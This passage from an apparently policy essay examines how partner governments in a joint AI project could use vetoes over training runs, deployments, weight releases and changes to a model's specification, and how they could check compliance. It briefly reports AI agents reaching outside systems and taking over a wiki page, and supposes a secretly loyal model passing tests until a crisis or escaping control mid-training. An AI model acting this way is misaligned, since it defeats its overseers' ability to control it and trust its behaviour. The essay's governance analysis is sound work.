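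The harm a deadlock would do also affects how partners can use a veto. If a shutdown would hurt one partner ten times as much as the other, the less dependent partner could threaten to refuse consent unless it got something unrelated. If both depended heavily on the model, neither could threaten a shutdown very convincingly. Britain's refusal to fire a Thor was believable partly because refusing would normally have done Britain no harm.

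### Five decisions compared

The frequencies in this table are rough estimates, based mainly on OpenAI's recent practice. A single joint project might release fewer models.

| Decision | How often | Time available | Cost of deadlock | Would partners notice a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a large training run | A few times a year | Weeks or months | Some of the lead over rivals | Only with instruments in the data centre |
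| Setting or changing the alignment target | Text: several times a year. Behaviour: about monthly | Weeks, or hours for a dangerous fault | Low if the old target is tolerable | New text: yes. Different training: often not |
| First deployment | Every month or two | Weeks | Delayed benefits and defences | Public release: yes. Internal use: probably not |
| Release of weights | Rarely | No deadline | Low | Publication: yes, but too late. Secret copy: no |
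| Daily use | Constantly | Seconds | High and rising | Rarely |

Releasing model weights is the decision best suited to a veto. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mention only one such release between May 2025 and August 2026. If the partners disagree, the weights stay private and can still be published a year later. Nobody can undo a publication, so a working lock would have to enforce the veto.

Large training runs also suit a veto fairly well. In August OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, the first time it had done so over safety, according to Fortune (2026). eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the pause covered the company's largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. If a leading company can wait two weeks in a competitive market, a joint project with a comfortable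 lead could wait longer, though its lead would limit how long. A four-month deadlock could use up a lead as large as the one the best closed models now have over open-weight models. Forethought's list of major decisions leaves out the start of training, and the allies should ask for it to be added.

A joint veto would have to apply during training as well as at the start, because a model gains abilities as it trains. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, warns that a sufficiently powerful model could escape human control before training ends. The report, which concerns a purely American project, proposes a board of technical experts with binding power over training new models and giving existing ones wider permissions. At set checkpoints, developers would have to make a positive case for safety before continuing.

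The spacing of the checkpoints would determine how often a partner could use its veto. When Hastings-Woodhouse wrote, OpenAI's safety framework called for new tests at every doubling of effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms), Anthropic's at every fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. A tenfold increase would therefore trigger three rounds of tests under OpenAI's rule and one under each of the other two.

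An emergency stop should not need joint consent. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded "last night" that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its Astra model. Six governments would probably have taken longer to agree. Hastings-Woodhouse would let either the technical staff or the leadership trigger a pause. The partners could then veto resuming training.

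A model's first deployment can usually wait as well. OpenAI slowed its work on Astra and expanded its testing before any release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Early mistakes are also reversible. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a new version of its o4-mini model within a week, after its monitoring found more flagged content. A model for cyber defence is harder to delay, since waiting could leave members exposed to attackers.

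It is hard to say what counts as a deployment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September release again describes one model in two forms, Fable 5.1 for the public and Mythos 5.1 for vetted users. Anthropic lets anyone use Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in source code, one of the things that had worried the US government in June. A treaty would have to state whether the veto covered only the launch or also later changes to the safeguards and the list of users.

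Internal use is a bigger gap. A developer can use a model for its own research, including training the next model, without releasing it. The partners might not hear if something went wrong. Fortune also reported that OpenAI had failed to disclose an incident in which a group of its agents took over a German wiki page.

A veto does not suit daily use of the model. The partners cannot vote on each request, and a general shutdown is too drastic for an ordinary dispute. They can agree on limits in advance and check records afterwards. A government that wants a say in how the model treats its citizens, or how it responds to a request for military help, must therefore get it mainly by influencing the alignment target.

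### What the partners would be signing

Unlike a warhead, an AI agent chooses its own steps towards a goal. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey describe reports from July 2026 that models under test had reached outside systems. Partners who agree on an alignment target are therefore instructing a system that will act in situations they never discussed.

This matters most to people who want to postpone questions of value. Suppose the members agree that the model must not favour any one country, but postpone deciding whom it should ultimately serve. A veto over the target text keeps that decision open only if training produces a model that behaves as the text requires and nobody can change the model alone afterwards.

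The text itself may leave a lot undecided. In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) used AI models to divide OpenAI's Model Spec into 405 rules, each with a condition and a required behaviour. They grouped related rules of equal authority and had a model search for situations where two rules applied and no response could satisfy both. The model proposed 13 conflicts, and the researchers confirmed five by hand.

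In one of the five, a user asks the model to add comments to some faulty code and to reply with nothing but the code. The model has to break either the rule against changing what the user did not ask it to change or the rule that the code it produces must run.

Five conflicts among 405 rules are few, and this one is harmless. But a text negotiated by nine governments would probably contain more, because diplomats often settle disagreements with wording that each side can read in its own way. *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes that when principles conflict or leave gaps, the training algorithms and the people who rate a model's answers have substantial discretion. In Forethought's project, much of that discretion would go to the company that trained the model. The members could reduce it by agreeing on worked examples as well as principles, and by requiring consent to change either.

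### Does the model follow the text?

Recent models follow their specifications better than older ones did, but far from perfectly. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested OpenAI's models with 596 prompts covering 225 clauses of the Model Spec. Another OpenAI model graded each answer from 1 to 7, and only a 6 or 7 counted as compliant. GPT-4o complied 72 percent of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89 percent and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87 percent. Some of the improvement is unsurprising, since OpenAI changed the Model Spec after training the older models.

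*How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* tested models in long conversations designed to provoke violations. Measured against Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, the violation rate fell from 15 percent for Sonnet 4 to 2 percent for Sonnet 4.6. *SpecEval* (Ahmed et al., 2026) examined 16 models from six developers and found consistency gaps of up to 20 percent, even when each developer's own model was the judge.

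The researchers used different texts, tests and pass marks, so these figures do not prove that Claude is more obedient than GPT. They are also averages, and the partners would care most about a few clauses in rare circumstances. Guo and Wolfe averaged fewer than three prompts per clause, and a model that broke a clause half the time would still pass three tests in a row one time in eight. Their prompts were also simple and everyday, and did not cover models working as agents. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously.

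A model secretly loyal to one government could do well on all of these tests by following the agreed text until a crisis. As Chan points out in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, a developer is unlikely to disclose such a loyalty in a published specification, so a model that follows the specification could still have one. The partners would need to inspect the training data and run their own tests, with graders that the developer did not control. They would also need to know which version of the specification the developer had used for the model. Xie and colleagues note that outsiders do not know this, but a treaty could easily give members a right to that information.

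### Changes after signing

OpenAI's release notes record four revisions of the Model Spec between September 2025 and August 2026, and five changes to the style or behaviour of its everyday models between January and May 2026. A developer can change a model's behaviour without changing the specification, for example by training the model further or editing its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a conversation begins). It can also rewrite the specification without changing the model, and Chan warns that developers might do this in response to public criticism.

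Some changes happen without a decision by anyone in charge. In January 2026 OpenAI accidentally shortened the thinking time of GPT-5.2 at one setting and took 25 days to fully restore it. In July 2025 an unauthorised change to the system prompt led xAI's model Grok to post frequent antisemitic comments, according to Chan.

Joint consent would therefore have to cover the whole system that people use, including the weights, the system prompt and the safeguards. The hardware fingerprints described earlier could reveal any change to the weights, and Chan suggests a similar check for system prompts. But a fingerprint can't distinguish a harmless fix from a betrayal of the other parties. At OpenAI's pace of updates, the parties would have to vote roughly once a month to approve every change.

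The partners could let the developer make small changes and report them, then test each new version against the last version they jointly approved. Comparing it only with the previous version would miss gradual drift. Ten changes that each made the model one percentage point more favourable to one country might individually look like noise, but the combined ten-point gap would be much easier to detect.

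Deadlock over the target does little damage unless the old target is harmful. In October 2025 OpenAI added guidance on users who show signs of delusions or mania, and a government that blocked such a change to win a concession elsewhere would leave vulnerable people at risk. An urgent change could take effect immediately and lapse after, say, 30 days unless the partners approved it. Intelsat's 60-day rule let the United States gain by waiting, but under this rule the member that wanted the change would have to seek agreement to keep it.

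Consent would also have to extend to every model trained from the joint weights. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* calls itself the final authority on the company's vision for Claude, but Anthropic wrote it for its general-access models and says that some specialised models do not fully fit it. A military model could easily become a similar exception in a joint project. If the strongest member could decide alone what that model was trained to do, it might settle the postponed questions by force without changing the agreed text.

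A promise to consult would be a lighter arrangement than a veto. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the blogger thezvi would like Anthropic to commit to consulting Amanda Askell, who helped write the constitution, and the newest Claude Opus model on every amendment, and to say publicly if it overrides either of them. This would make changes visible without slowing them. But a government that wants to keep a question open needs a veto, because hearing about an override afterwards may be too late.

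### Majority votes for everything else

Supporters of joint projects can reply that shared bodies make frequent decisions by majority vote or leave them to managers, and keep the veto for a few important matters. Intelsat worked this way, Urenco still does, and Forethought's project would too, partly for speed.

The reply is right that a permanent board could manage the workload. Based on the rough frequencies above, the board might vote 15 or 20 times a year on training runs, deployments, weight releases and important changes to the target.

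Forethought's proposal is less convincing about control. The United States would hold a majority of votes in the project, as it did at first in Intelsat, so it could decide alone on anything not reserved for joint approval. This mattered less with satellites, because routine votes could not redesign a satellite already in orbit. Routine decisions about training data, prompts and access can gradually turn an AI model into something the partners never approved.

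Somebody also has to decide which changes are important enough for the list. Forethought reserves only "fundamental aspects" of the model specification. If a simple majority decided what was fundamental, the United States could keep any change from going to the special vote. The treaty could instead let any three founders declare a change fundamental. But they could then hold up harmless changes to win favours, so the treaty would need to limit how often they could use this power.
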